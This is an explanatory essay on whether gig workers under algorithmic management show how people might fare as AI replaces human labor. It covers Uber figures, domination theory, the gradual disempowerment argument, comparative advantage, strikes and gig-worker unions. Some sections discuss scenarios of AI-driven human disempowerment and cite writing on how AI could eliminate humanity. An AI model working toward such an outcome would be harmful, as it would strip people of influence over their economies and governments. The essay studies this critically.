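# Gig work as evidence about a future that no longer needs human labor

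## What is gig work, and why compare it with a future run by AI?

Gig work is paid work that people take on one task at a time, usually as independent contractors rather than employees. The best-known kind runs through gig platforms, companies such as Uber, Lyft and Deliveroo whose apps match customers with drivers or couriers. Gig work also includes freelancing, which is sometimes highly paid, and tiny piece-rate jobs on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which sometimes pay two or three dollars an hour. But writers who compare gig work with a future in which AI runs much of the economy usually have drivers and couriers in mind.

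A contractor generally has no guaranteed hours, minimum wage, sick pay or paid holiday. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, by the political theorists Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), describes how the company lowers its costs by paying for labor only when it has a task to hand out, which makes the worker's income less secure. A driver who waits in a car park for forty minutes with the app open typically earns nothing for that time.

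Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, told investors in May 2026, on Uber's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), that the company had passed 10 million drivers and couriers worldwide. That is a headcount, not a count of full-time jobs, so a student who delivers on Friday nights presumably counts as much as someone who drives sixty hours a week. Uber (2026) reported 4.1 billion trips and 215 million monthly customers for July to September 2026, and these workers made nearly all of those trips.

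### A shift, from the worker's side

A shift begins when the driver goes online in the app, and nobody schedules it in advance. Software matches the driver with a nearby request, and the driver has a short time to accept or decline it.

The company decides how much the driver knows at that moment. When the researchers Rosenblat and Stark studied Uber in 2016, the app showed drivers the passenger's average rating but not the destination, so a driver could not tell whether the trip would be too short to be profitable or would end somewhere with no passenger for the drive back. That evidence is ten years old, and the screens have since changed in many places, but the company still decides what they show.

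Software also sets the pay. Under dynamic pricing, the price of each job changes in real time, and workers have no say in whether or how it changes. Muldoon and Raekstad report that in a number of countries dynamic pricing has replaced hourly rates and even fixed payments per job. A higher price at six o'clock on a wet Friday brings workers onto the streets without anyone scheduling them. Prices are based on predicted rather than current demand, and the predictions are often wrong. Companies can also tailor prices to each worker, using what that worker has accepted before.

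Gig workers also have some choice in how they respond to the algorithm. Lindsey Cameron, a professor at the Wharton business school who studies ride-hailing drivers, told Knowledge at Wharton that a driver may complete only a dozen rides in a typical shift but will interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times. Some drivers follow every suggestion in the hope of being rewarded. Others switch the app off and on, move to busier areas, or turn down several rides in a row to try to raise the surge price. Cameron considers these choices small but real, and says they also benefit the company because drivers who feel some control stay online longer.

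Workers who refuse too many offers get lower scores and then fewer chances to earn, according to *Platform Cooperativism and the Political Philosophy of Workplace Technologies*, a text from the Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which promotes worker-owned platforms. Customer ratings work in a similar way. Drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed for a 2015 study said that a score below 4.7 out of 5 frustrated them and made them fear for their jobs. High scores can bring guaranteed hourly pay or a role mentoring new recruits. Low scores can lead to a review or to deactivation, the platforms' word for closing a worker's account, which in practice means firing. Muldoon and Raekstad cite cases in which an algorithm deleted accounts without warning and the workers had no right to contest the decision.

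### What the software decides and what people still decide

Researchers call this arrangement algorithmic management. Cameron defines it as an algorithm making the decisions that a human manager would typically make about hiring, firing, evaluating or disciplining workers. Möhlmann and Zalmanson, in a 2017 definition that Muldoon and Raekstad quote, add continuous tracking of workers and automatic implementation of the algorithm's decisions. Automatic implementation matters because a manager who reads a performance chart and then decides whom to warn is only using software, while under full algorithmic management the system sends the warning without a manager.

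On a ride-hailing platform, software does most of what a dispatcher or shift supervisor used to do. It allocates jobs, sets prices, keeps scores and issues at least some of the penalties. Senior managers and owners still set the platform's goals and rules, such as which cities to enter, what the pricing should achieve and how low a rating may fall before an account closes. A small staff monitors the system and fixes or adjusts it when needed. Customers do much of the evaluating, unpaid. Workers can decide whether to turn up at all, a choice most employees lack.

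Gig work largely removes the human supervisor a worker could argue with. Workers who query a decision often get a template reply or an automated question-and-answer page, and they may be unable to tell whether a person or a program made the decision. So drivers compare notes in WhatsApp and Facebook groups and try to guess how the system works. Muldoon and Raekstad quote a courier who wrote about working for Deliveroo and missed the ordinary compromises a human supervisor makes about how the work gets done. Cameron addresses the same problem by advising companies to avoid hard cut-offs for dismissal and to include people in the appeals process.

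Companies also use software to manage workers outside gig platforms. Cameron points to warehouse workers, supermarket cashiers whose scanning speed an algorithm may be measuring, and the keystroke trackers that spread among office workers at home during the pandemic. This kind of management is easiest to see in ride-hailing, because drivers deal with the company almost entirely through its software.

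### Algorithmic domination

Muldoon and Raekstad give the clearest statement of what might be wrong with gig work. They start from the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is unfree when someone else has uncontrolled power over them, even if that power does them no harm. In their definition, one person dominates another exactly when the first can interfere with the second's choices and the second has no control over how the first uses that power. Interference can mean making an option worse as well as removing it. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Philip Pettit, a person is choosing between X, Y and Z when someone attaches a penalty to Z. The person can still choose Z, but only with the penalty. A driver who may decline a ride, but whose score drops each time, is in roughly this position.

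Algorithmic domination is the case in which an algorithm directly determines, in whole or in part, how such a power operates. "Directly" means that instructions can reach the worker without a human interpreting them or deciding on them. Muldoon and Raekstad argue that the apps enlarge each of the powers any boss has (control of information, of who does which task and how, and of assessment and reward). Software can alter the options of thousands of workers from minute to minute, while a human supervisor is limited in how many people he can watch and how often he can change his mind. Under their definition, which ties domination to the capacity to interfere, this added capacity increases domination.

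The argument is conceptual, and its empirical support comes from other people's studies of drivers and couriers, mostly from 2015 to 2021. Its definition also implies that nearly every employer, even a generous one, dominates its workers, because higher pay does not give workers control over the power that sets the pay. Gig workers can therefore be "more dominated" without being worse off, and many of them don't think they are worse off. Cameron found that most of the people she talked to enjoyed app-based work or at least preferred it to their alternatives, and she coined the phrase "good bad job" for work that people like despite its structural problems. Shaf Hussain, a London courier who appears in Resilience's *Gigification* (2025), says the gig economy offers no rights and no protection, but he also doubts that he could ever work for someone again: "I've not got any human boss on me."

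Companies defend gig work in much the same terms, as the freedom to choose when, where and how to work. Hickson (2023), in *Freedom, domination and the gig economy*, argues that this idea of freedom hides serious threats to gig workers' liberty. Hussain can be right that he has no human boss and still be subject to a power he cannot control. That argument will not be decisive for someone who judges a job by whether its workers would choose it again, but it shows why a worker's satisfaction does not settle the republican complaint about such power.

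Muldoon and Raekstad argue that owners and managers use the algorithm to dominate workers, and that the algorithm itself dominates nobody. They consider a fictional lawgiver who sets up automata to rule his subjects and dies soon afterwards. They accept that the subjects would suffer algorithmic domination, but leave open whether an impersonal system can itself be a dominator. They think the workplace case is clear, because even if the software one day needed little or no human intervention, the bosses would still be responsible for choosing to install it and keep it running.

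They also deny that the technology has to work this way. CoopCycle, a federation of courier cooperatives, uses dispatch software that tracks location, matches couriers with orders and calculates routes, much as a commercial app does, but the couriers own the business and can decide what the software should aim for. Christiaens (2024), who also sees worker-owned platforms as a route to autonomy, warns that they must overcome serious challenges to become a realistic alternative. Still, the example shows that taking directions from software is different from having no control over whoever sets it up. The charge of domination is based on that lack of control.

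### From couriers to everyone else

One reason to treat gig work as evidence about AI is that couriers may already work under an early version of the controls other workers will face later. Cameron argues that new tools of control are tried first on the most vulnerable workers and then spread. Her example is predictive algorithms, which officials used on prisoners seeking parole before other fields adopted them. Resilience claims that as AI advances, the outcome of gig workers' struggle for their rights will affect everyone.

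The fuller argument is reconstructed from these sources, none of which states all of it. Millions of people already take instructions from software that they cannot inspect, question or overrule. That software is crude by the standards of current AI. Better systems will manage more kinds of work more closely, with fewer human overseers. So anyone who wants to know how people fare when machines direct them should look at drivers and couriers today. Muldoon and Raekstad supply the first step and say that their concept extends to other workplaces. They do not draw the final conclusion, because they study the power that bosses have over workers, and a future in which AI also displaces the bosses would be different.

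Arguments like this depend on a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge what to expect of a new one. Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, and the customer checks how long other kitchens took. If her neighbors' kitchens took eight weeks on average, eight looks like a fair guess. But if her house is a hundred years old and theirs are new, a better comparison may be other old houses, where builders found bad wiring behind the plaster and the job took four months. Both sets of records are accurate, and her forecast depends on whether she thinks the neighborhood or the age of the house matters more.

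Most writers on gig work focus on the fact that software directs the workers. Another possible defining feature is that the platforms need the workers they direct. In its third-quarter results, Uber lists its ability to attract drivers among the risks for investors. In August 2026, on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi said that rival food-delivery companies in Brazil were competing for the same motorbike riders and had significantly raised the cost of securing them. In November, with fuel prices up and the holiday season coming, finance chief Balaji Krishnamurthy said that Uber faced "supply constraints rather than demand constraints", as Mint's *Uber flags fuel-cost impact on India mobility business* (2026) reported. Uber was spending money to recruit and keep drivers.

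Driverless cars have barely reduced this dependence so far. Khosrowshahi said on the August call that autonomous vehicles make hundreds of thousands of Uber's 300 million weekly trips, or less than 0.5%. Uber expects to have more than 2,000 fully driverless vehicles on its platform in 2027. If each made 30 trips a day, near the top of the range Khosrowshahi gave for current vehicles, 2,000 of them would handle about one in 700 of Uber's current trips. The automotive analyst Stephanie Brinley said in Observer's *Uber CEO Dara Khosrowshahi Ramps Up Robotaxi Deals as Freight Revenue Jumps* (2026) that operators have yet to prove that a robotaxi fleet costs less than paying drivers.

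Gig platforms use software to direct people to a degree few employers have matched, but the platforms would stop working within the hour if all those people logged off. Drivers and couriers know this, which is why they can strike and lobby with some hope of a result. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation. It concerns people whose work nobody needs any more. A courier in 2026 resembles those people in having little say over the system that assigns her work, but differs from them because deliveries still depend on her. Whether gig work is evidence about their future depends on which of these two facts explains how couriers fare today.

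## What does the gradual disempowerment argument say about being needed?

The main premise of the gradual disempowerment argument is that economies and governments have served ordinary people largely because they could not function without them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the argument in a January 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, and published an eleven-page version under a new title that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The argument requires only that something cheaper and better can do more and more of what people used to do, not that any AI system plots against them.

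The January paper builds the argument from six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and states broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems serving them in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting, and by supplying the work and thinking on which the systems rely.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human work and thinking, both of these lose strength, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
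4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may be more effective than humans at earning those rewards.
5. The systems affect one another. A firm that grows rich from automation can spend the money on changing the law, which may make it richer still.
6. If several systems drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps unable to feed themselves.

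### Explicit and implicit alignment

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to do what its designers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word more loosely to institutions, so that an economy is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. In their abstract, they distinguish "explicit human control mechanisms (like voting and consumer choice)" from the implicit alignment that comes from "societal systems' reliance on human participation to function".

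Customers who switch to a café that pays its growers better, and baristas who strike for higher wages, are both trying to change how the coffee business behaves. This is explicit alignment. Implicit alignment can arise without anyone trying to change the business. The café needs baristas, pickers and truck drivers, so it has to pay them something. The government that taxes the café has a reason to keep those workers healthy and teach them to read. And because the workers spend some of their wages on coffee, growers have a reason to plant it. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit alignment because they have never seen an economy without it.

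A strike is an explicit act, but its force comes from the employer's reliance on the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect unions and strikes to lose force once employers can use AI workers instead. Even if the law still protected the right to strike and a café's baristas were just as united, the café would open without them. Boycotts would also weaken, because they depend on customers having money to withhold, and most people get their money from wages.

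Voting doesn't depend directly on having a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is legally true, but Kulveit and colleagues claim that governments will respond less to voters whose work they no longer rely on, even if elections continue. Only evidence about how governments behave can settle that claim.

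### From wages to influence

The economic part of the argument starts from the fact that most adults own little that earns them an income, so they sell their labor. Their wages give them money to spend, and firms profit by producing what people with money will buy. Workers therefore direct production through their purchases.

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it could substitute for human thinking across nearly all tasks at once. When an employer can buy the same work for less by using an AI system, the payment goes to whoever owns or runs the system. The former worker has less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what she wants.

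Workers can lose influence over the economy without becoming poor. Suppose wages make up $60 of every $100 of income. AI then raises total income tenfold, to $1,000, while wages rise to $80. Workers are a third richer, but wages have fallen from 60% of all income to 8%. A firm deciding whether to build apartments or data centers will give most weight to how the other $920 is spent.

Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people may live better than before while their share of control shrinks. Under absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get what they need, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The first can lead to the second. If rents in the example also rose tenfold, the workers with $80 would struggle badly to pay them.

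*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the most extreme version of the relative case, in which humans remain "numerous and materially prosperous" but have lost all meaningful influence over where civilization is going. It counts this disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence.

Some people doubt that a falling share of power is a harm. When Kulveit (2025) shared the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett replied that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and that people don't generally see this as bad. He asked whether disempowering humans gradually and peacefully could even be good from an impartial ethical perspective. Barnett is right that losing relative power need not hurt anyone. But the aristocrats lost influence to other humans, in economies that still had to feed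 and house human workers. Humans who lost influence to AI could not count on living in such an economy.

### Four pressures to adopt AI

An employer who disliked all this might still go along with it. Kulveit and colleagues describe four pressures toward adoption, of which competition is the most obvious. A firm that keeps its workers after a rival has replaced theirs with AI will have higher costs, and a firm whose managers check every decision will be slower. Scalability adds to the pressure, because a company can add a thousand copies of an AI system just by paying for the computing power, whereas it would have to find and train each of a thousand more human experts.

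*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governance gaps encourage automation. The law attaches minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes to human labor and has few equivalents for AI, so an employer can avoid those costs by automating. Gig platforms probably have less of this incentive than other employers, because they already avoid many of these obligations by using contractors.

Anticipatory disinvestment, the least familiar of the four, means that people stop investing in human skills before machines can replace them. A student who expects AI to take over translation picks another degree, and an agency that expects the same stops training juniors. Ten years later good translators are scarce, so the agency switches to AI even if the AI is mediocre. Similarly, a gig platform that expected robotaxis in a city by 2028 would have less reason to offer its drivers a pension plan in 2026,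 even though it still needed them all.

These pressures all push toward human disempowerment. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out the organized resistance they would provoke.

### Capital and comparative advantage

The most direct replies to the economic argument concern income that doesn't come from wages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that people would stop earning wages but points out that humans would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to those human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from more and more copies may push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax whatever is left. The author therefore expects economic power to concentrate in a small fraction of humanity, and sees little reason to think that everyone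 would lose it. The author guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though the technical problem of aligning AI has been solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* made a similar argument, agreeing that society's alignment with human interests probably relies on human labor but not seeing how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. One of the paper's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen without any of the commenter's assumptions fully breaking down, and expected the assumption about AI rights to fail first. An AI system with a legal right to own property could keep what it earned.

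Kulveit discussed property again in February 2026, in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) He argues that a property right often amounts to "some row exists in a database run by the state or a corporation", and that it lasts only as long as someone with power is willing to enforce it. Economists usually assume instead that owners will keep what they own. His argument shows only that human ownership could fail.

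The dispute about capital changes very little for a courier with no savings. Both sides expect her wages to end, and both see a risk that the state will stop looking after her interests. They disagree about whether a small group of owners and officials would keep power after she and most other people had lost it. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a careers-advice charity's profile of the problem, reports that people still disagree about how serious the problem is and how it relates to other AI alignment concerns.

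Other critics deny that wages would end. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at everything. A surgeon may drive better than any chauffeur, but she hires one so that she can spend the time operating. *On comparative advantage and AGI* discusses a tool that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built to illustrate how the principle applies when AI is substantially better than people at every task. In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) responds to critics of his earlier argument that AGI would not make human labor worthless. One of their most common objections was that engines put horses out of work, even though horses must have had a comparative advantage in something.

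Kulveit answers that the surgeon can't be in two places at once, but an AI system can, because its owner can start another copy. Having the AI drive then costs only as much as running that copy. He argues that comparative advantage still holds, but that it is consistent with a price for human labor of one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. At that price, the trouble of dealing with a slow human could make the labor worthless. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a gradual disempowerment researcher's 2026 reply to the essayist David Oks, also allows that Oks may be right about comparative advantage and still wrong about how ordinary people will do.

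Kulveit's example of work that AI already does cheaply is routine copywriting, where an employer only needs to run another copy of the program. But a robotaxi company that wants one more driver has to buy another car and find somewhere to charge and clean it. His reply to the comparative advantage argument is therefore weaker for drivers and couriers than for office workers, at least while the machines remain expensive.

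### Must labor become unnecessary?

Comparative advantage raises a problem for the argument. If people could keep working, but only for almost nothing, would the economy still "need" them in the sense that protects them? Kulveit and colleagues write about this in two ways, and the value of gig work as evidence depends on which one we adopt.

Some of the argument's wording suggests an all-or-nothing reading, in which people are protected as long as the economy needs them and lose that protection once it doesn't. According to the summary of the January paper, human-friendly institutions are stable only because human participation is necessary.

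Several related works use similar language. The 2026 position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* predicts that governments will become far less responsive to citizens "since they will no longer need their support". In their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine expect powerful actors to "lose their incentive to invest in regular people" once AGI arrives.

Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), an earlier version of the idea, also focuses on the end point. He asks what would happen to democracy if human labor lost nearly all of its value. He draws on theories that democracy spread partly because industrialization gave elites less to fear from ordinary people's demands and more to fear from refusing them. With full automation, he argues, strikes and resistance to conscription would no longer put pressure on a government, and elites would have little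 reason left to make concessions. He would bet on a major decline of democracy, though he warns that theories about why democracy spread are very hard to confirm.

Other passages support a graded reading, on which people's influence falls as their labor matters less. The July abstract warns of an "incremental erosion of human influence" and predicts that AI can "weaken" both kinds of alignment as it "increasingly replaces human labor and cognition". The January paper's claim about reliance also fits this reading, since it links less reliance to less alignment. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (December 2024), Laine similarly wrote that AI "will shift the relative importance of human v non-human factors of production", and that this would reduce society's incentives to care about humans.

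*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) turns the graded reading into a mathematical model. It defines human economic power as the fraction of all labor income that humans receive, counting work done by AGI as labor. This fraction and the human wage both start at 1, when humans do all the work. As AGI takes over a larger share, the wage decays at a speed set by a constant, and human economic power falls continuously, reaching 0 when AGI does everything. This decline is an assumption of the model and isn't tested against data. Defining power as a share of income also leaves out what workers can do by stopping work. For example, a dozen air traffic controllers can close an airport within hours, even though they earn a tiny share of its revenue.

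A model by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) separates having work from being essential. Restrepo supposes that AGI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. He divides that work into bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to grow unhindered, and supplementary work, which it can grow without. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans. Labor's share of national income still goes to zero. People in this model can have jobs that only humans do, yet the economy could keep growing if they all stopped working.

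Workers' leverage, then, depends on how much stops when they stop working, and this doesn't have to fall at the same rate as their share of the work. Suppose a ride company relies on drivers for 90 of every 100 trips and has no spare robotaxis. If the drivers strike, it loses 90 trips. Later, robotaxis supply half the trips, and the company has enough idle ones to cover another 20. It now loses only 30 trips in a strike. The drivers' share of the work has fallen by less than half, from 90 trips to 50, but the number of trips lost to a strike has fallen by two-thirds.

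People could also lose influence while employers still need them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, suggests that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win business but their output reflects human values less well than purely human work does, important work will drift away from human values even while people are still employed to do it. The study offers this as a possibility and doesn't claim to have observed it across an economy.

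On balance, the graded reading fits the argument better. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss that builds up through incremental improvements in AI, which would be odd if nothing happened until the last worker became unnecessary. Anticipatory disinvestment also begins before AI replaces any workers. The all-or-nothing wording makes most sense as a description of where the process ends. But Kulveit and colleagues don't establish how fast influence falls along the way, and the strike example suggests it could fall faster than labor's share of the work.

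If the all-or-nothing reading were right, gig work in 2026 would be almost no evidence about a future without human labor, because human workers still make nearly all of the trips. On the graded reading, cities where robotaxis have taken part of the market are informative, since drivers there should already be losing leverage. Even those cities would show only a small part of the process, because implicit alignment depends on how much the whole economy relies on people. Drivers could lose all their leverage over Uber while that reliance hardly changed. A driver who loses her work to a robotaxi may still find a job in a warehouse or a care home, and her government would then go on taxing her wages and have much the same reasons as before to keep her fit for work.

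Gig work today also tests Kulveit and colleagues' premise that being needed protects people, because there are still few robotaxis and platforms rely almost completely on their drivers and couriers. If these workers have been able to use that reliance to win better pay or more say over the software, the premise gains support. If they have won very little, being needed protects people less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, and the workers would have less to lose when platforms stop needing them.

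## How do platform workers use the platforms' need for them, and what has it won?

Drivers and couriers have four main ways to use a platform's need for them. They can log off together to push up the price of a ride, go on strike, quit, or lobby for laws. The first three withhold labor, and so far they have mostly won sums that were small or didn't last. The more durable gains have come through legislatures and labor boards. This record gives only modest support to the premise that being needed protects people, but strikes have sometimes brought a government in on the workers' side, which is stronger evidence for it.

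### Logging off to raise the fare

In a surge log-off, drivers use the platform's pricing software to raise their fares. A group waiting near an airport agrees to switch off the app at the same moment. The software detects many requests but hardly any drivers, so it raises the price in that area. The drivers then switch the app back on and take passengers at the higher price. In May 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport did this several times a night, for a minute or two at a time, as flights came in.

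*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) includes this tactic in a table of 30 cases of people acting together to get a better result out of an algorithm. The cases come from searches of forums, Facebook groups, newspapers and academic papers. About a dozen involve drivers or couriers. The others range from freelancers on Upwork to a singer who asked fans to play a song repeatedly so that it would rise in Spotify's rankings. The drivers often pool information, for instance by telling each other whether an area with supposedly higher prices really pays more. Amazon Flex couriers hung phones in trees and synced them with their own, because the app favored whoever seemed closest to the work.

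Only three of the driver and courier cases depend on withholding labor from the platform: the surge log-off; the #DeclineNow campaign, in which DoorDash couriers refused low-paying orders; and a day when Postmates couriers accepted only one type of offer. The table leaves out ordinary strikes and doesn't record what each action earned, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

A surge log-off brings in money quickly, but the money comes from passengers, and the company presumably still takes its share of the higher fare. The pay formula doesn't change, so the drivers have to log off together again when the next flights land, and they can do this only until the company changes the software.

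### Striking

Strikes are far more common than the tactics in that table. Sigg and colleagues mention an archive of more than 500 accounts of strikes, protests, open letters and other collective action in the technology industry. They also cite the Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest, built from media reports, in which Bessa and colleagues identified pay as the most important cause of protest in 2022.

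Platform workers usually strike by logging off and making a demand, but it is hard to tell how many have joined. A factory manager can count absences against a rota, but Uber has no rota, so when fewer drivers are online, some may be striking while others are ill, working for Lyft or staying in because of the rain. Working-Class Perspectives' *The Challenges of Organizing “Gig” Workers* discusses a log-off by Uber drivers in Los Angeles and answers "Who knows?" to the question of whether it worked. The drivers were protesting against the company's decision to take a larger share of each fare.

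The company could estimate how many drivers joined the strike by comparing that day's log-ins with an ordinary Wednesday's, but it has little reason to publish the result, and the strikers don't have the records. Counting completed trips wouldn't settle the question either, because a shortage of drivers raises prices, which brings out other drivers who might have stayed at home and could replace some of the strikers.

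On May 8, 2019, two days before Uber's shares began trading, drivers in several American cities and in London logged off. They chose the date because Uber would be sensitive to bad news. The strike put their pay in the news while investors were deciding what the company was worth, but Uber announced no pay rise in response, and the listing went ahead on schedule. Uber had already warned investors in its prospectus that it expected drivers to become more dissatisfied as it cut their incentives. Its shares closed below the offer price on the first day, but Uber was also losing billions of dollars, so nobody can say how much the strike contributed, if at all.

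Seven years later the tactic had spread, but turnout could still be tiny. Hundreds of Mexican drivers and couriers stopped work for two hours on May 15, 2026, according to Labor Notes' *Mexico's Gig Workers Fight Efforts to Hollow Out Their Employee Status Win* (2026). They demanded fair rates, an end to unjustified deactivations and a collective agreement with Uber, Didi and Rappi. Their union, UNTA, said workers in Mexico City and five states took part, and app workers in at least 15 countries held similar stoppages. Mexico has about 1.2 million app-based workers, so even 1,000 strikers would have been fewer than one in a thousand. Almost six weeks later, the workers still had no collective agreement.

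Indian couriers have struck in much larger numbers. The Tribune's *End 10 min delivery gig workers launch nationwide strike against low pay* put turnout at a flash strike on December 25, 2025, at nearly 40,000 and cited reports of 50 to 60% disruption in many cities. A second strike followed on New Year's Eve, one of the platforms' busiest days. Inc42's *Delivery Platforms Log Record Festive Orders Despite Gig Workers’ Strike* gives both sides' figures. The Telangana Gig and Platform Workers Union said more than 200,000 workers had logged off nationwide. Deepinder Goyal, head of Eternal, which owns the delivery platforms Zomato and Blinkit, said over 450,000 workers had delivered a record of more than 7.5 million orders that day. CNN's *In India, door deliveries can come in under 10 minutes* estimated that "tens of thousands" had gone on strike.

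The union and Goyal could both be right, since the union counted workers on every platform and he counted orders on two. A record number of orders doesn't prove that the strike had no effect, because nobody knows how many the couriers would have delivered without it. But if Goyal's figures are accurate, most of his customers got their groceries.

The platforms offered incentives to work that day. Zomato promised earnings of up to 3,000 rupees and waived its penalties for declining or canceling orders, while Swiggy offered up to 10,000 rupees over two days, according to The Hitavada's *E-com, food delivery services largely unaffected by gig workers’ strike*. Eternal said this was standard practice during festive periods, and Goyal said the incentives were no higher than on earlier New Year's Eves. If the strike did raise the incentives, the extra money went to the people who kept working.

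A strike should hurt the platforms most on New Year's Eve, but couriers also lose the most by joining one that day. Workers in Delhi told Inc42 that they were reluctant to give up their earnings on such a busy day. Joining can also have longer-lasting consequences. One courier told The Tribune that Zomato had blocked his account after he took part in the protest. The smaller Christmas strike may have disrupted more deliveries because the platforms had less time to prepare, though the figures for the two days come from different people and may not be comparable.

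### Quitting

If enough drivers quit, the company has to pay more to replace them, even if the drivers never organized or made any demands. Something like this happened in the United States in 2021. Many drivers had stopped working during the pandemic, and passengers returned before they did. That April, Uber said it would spend $250 million on bonuses and other incentives to bring drivers back and recruit new ones.

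That is far more than any driver strike described here won from a platform, and no union negotiated it. But the drivers had stopped mostly because of the virus and the lack of passengers, not to put pressure on Uber. Uber also told them the higher earnings were likely to be temporary. The bonuses didn't protect them from a pay cut once there were enough drivers again, or give them a say in how the software treated them.

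Competition between platforms can give workers a milder form of the same power, because a courier can switch apps without changing her job. The bidding for motorbike riders in Brazil is an example.

Unions also warn that workers may quit, though this puts pressure on platforms only if the workers have somewhere better to go. On May 16, 2026, an Indian union called for a five-hour shutdown after a rise in fuel prices and demanded a minimum rate of 20 rupees per kilometer. According to Republic World's *No Zomato, Swiggy Today?*, the union's president, Seema Singh, said that without relief many workers might be forced to leave the sector.

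Some drivers respond to lower pay by working more. Margarita Penalosa, who drives for Uber and Lyft in Los Angeles, told Buhl (*California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push*, 2026) that she had made $30 an hour after expenses eight years earlier and now makes between $6 and $10. She drives most days of the week, sometimes for more than 14 hours, and covers an area from Palm Springs to Santa Barbara. If many drivers do the same, a platform that cuts pay could have more labor available, at least for a while.

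### Changing the law

California has had the most expensive fight over drivers' legal status. A state law that took effect in 2020 made it harder for companies to treat workers as contractors. When a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to comply that August, both companies said they would shut down their ride services in the state. An appeals court let them carry on as before while the case continued. In November voters passed Proposition 22, which kept the drivers as contractors and guaranteed them a minimum rate only for time on a job. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and their allies spent roughly $200 million on the campaign, compared with about $20 million by unions and other opponents.

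Uber and Lyft could gain leverage by threatening to shut down, much as workers do by threatening to strike, because drivers depended on the apps for income and passengers depended on them for transport. The companies could also hold out longer than most drivers can. Neither the threat nor the money necessarily decided the vote, though. Some drivers wanted to remain contractors, and drivers' survey answers on the question vary a good deal depending on how the survey describes the benefits of being an employee.

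Some unions have since stopped fighting over employment status and asked for bargaining rights instead. Phenomenal World's *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* describes the system that California adopted in October 2025. Once a union has signatures from 10% of the state's drivers, it receives a list of drivers' contact details. With 30%, it can represent all of them, and the companies must bargain with it. The unions estimate that California has 800,000 drivers, so 30% would be 240,000 signatures. The California Gig Workers Union reached 10% in June 2026. Uber and Lyft supported the law in exchange for concessions, including lower insurance requirements.

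Their support makes some organizers suspicious. Nicole Moore is president of the Rideshare Drivers Union, which is competing to represent the same drivers. Her union estimates that drivers take home an average of $6.20 an hour, counting unpaid waiting time. A 30% raise would bring that to $8.06, less than half of California's minimum wage of $16.90, which still wouldn't apply to them. Gridwise, a company that sells data about gig work, puts median pay at $21.92 per hour of driving, before expenses.

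Massachusetts is further along. Voters there approved a similar law in November 2024, and in May 2026 the App Drivers Union became the representative of about 70,000 drivers. Its director, Autumn Weintraub, told Phenomenal World that this was the first time anyone in the United States had forced Uber and Lyft to bargain with drivers. Supporters of the two laws hope for a first contract in each state in 2026.

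Uber drivers in Victoria, British Columbia, already have a union. More than 500 of the roughly 700 regular Uber drivers there signed union cards, according to Aird & Berlis' *Gig Worker Rights Expand in Canada as Uber Drivers Unionize in B.C*. The province certifies a union automatically once 55% of the workers sign, and in July 2025 its labor board certified the drivers' union, a branch of the United Food and Commercial Workers. After eight months of negotiation, the drivers approved a four-year contract on April 28, 2026, with 99% in favor, according to Phan Nay (2026), *Victoria Uber Drivers Get Wage Bonuses, Wellness Fund*. The contract covered about 1,000 people when it was approved.

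The union contract for Uber drivers in Victoria brings modest financial gains. From September 2026, Uber pays a quarterly bonus that starts at C$75 for 150 to 250 trips and reaches C$600 for more than 751. Even the top bonus comes to less than 80 cents a trip. Drivers also get a C$500 fund for sick pay or health benefits. They gained more in how Uber manages them through its software. UFCW 1518's *Uber drivers in Victoria ratify first-of-its-kind union contract* (2026) lists pay, suspensions, ratings and deactivations among the decisions drivers can now dispute, under a procedure with fixed time limits. Uber must also consult the union before it launches new products in the area. These rights give drivers some of the control over an employer's power that Muldoon and Raekstad find missing from gig work, though Uber said that how drivers use the app would not change.

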